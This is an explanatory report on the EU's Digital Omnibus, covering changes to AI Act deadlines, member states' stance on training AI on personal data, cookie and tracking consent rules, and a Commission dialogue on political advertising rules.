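The EU is reconsidering several of its rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The part that amends the AI Act has been in force since July 2026 and postpones some of the Act's deadlines. The part on personal data is still a proposal. In April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, member states opposed a clause that would let developers train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest. In October they accepted a version of it.

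Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that people would keep the right to object, and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb condemned the change as "digital expropriation" that creates massive loopholes for AI companies. The clause covers AI in general, so it could help a company that predicts ad clicks as well as one that detects tumours.

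White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to narrow. They also rejected the Commission's plan to make it easier to refuse tracking, under which people could have stated their choice once, for instance in their browser, and websites would have had to respect it for at least six months. The plan might have affected web advertising the way Apple's prompt affected advertising in apps. Instead, member states would let websites set more cookies without consent, including those that measure audiences.

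The final law could look quite different, because the European Parliament has yet to agree its position. Its political camps were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

The rules on political ads may change as well. On 4 November 2026 the European Commission met companies and other interested groups to discuss how to make the rules clearer and easier to follow, according to its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026). If simpler rules brought Meta and Google back to political advertising, the two companies would again earn money by predicting which voters will respond to an ad.
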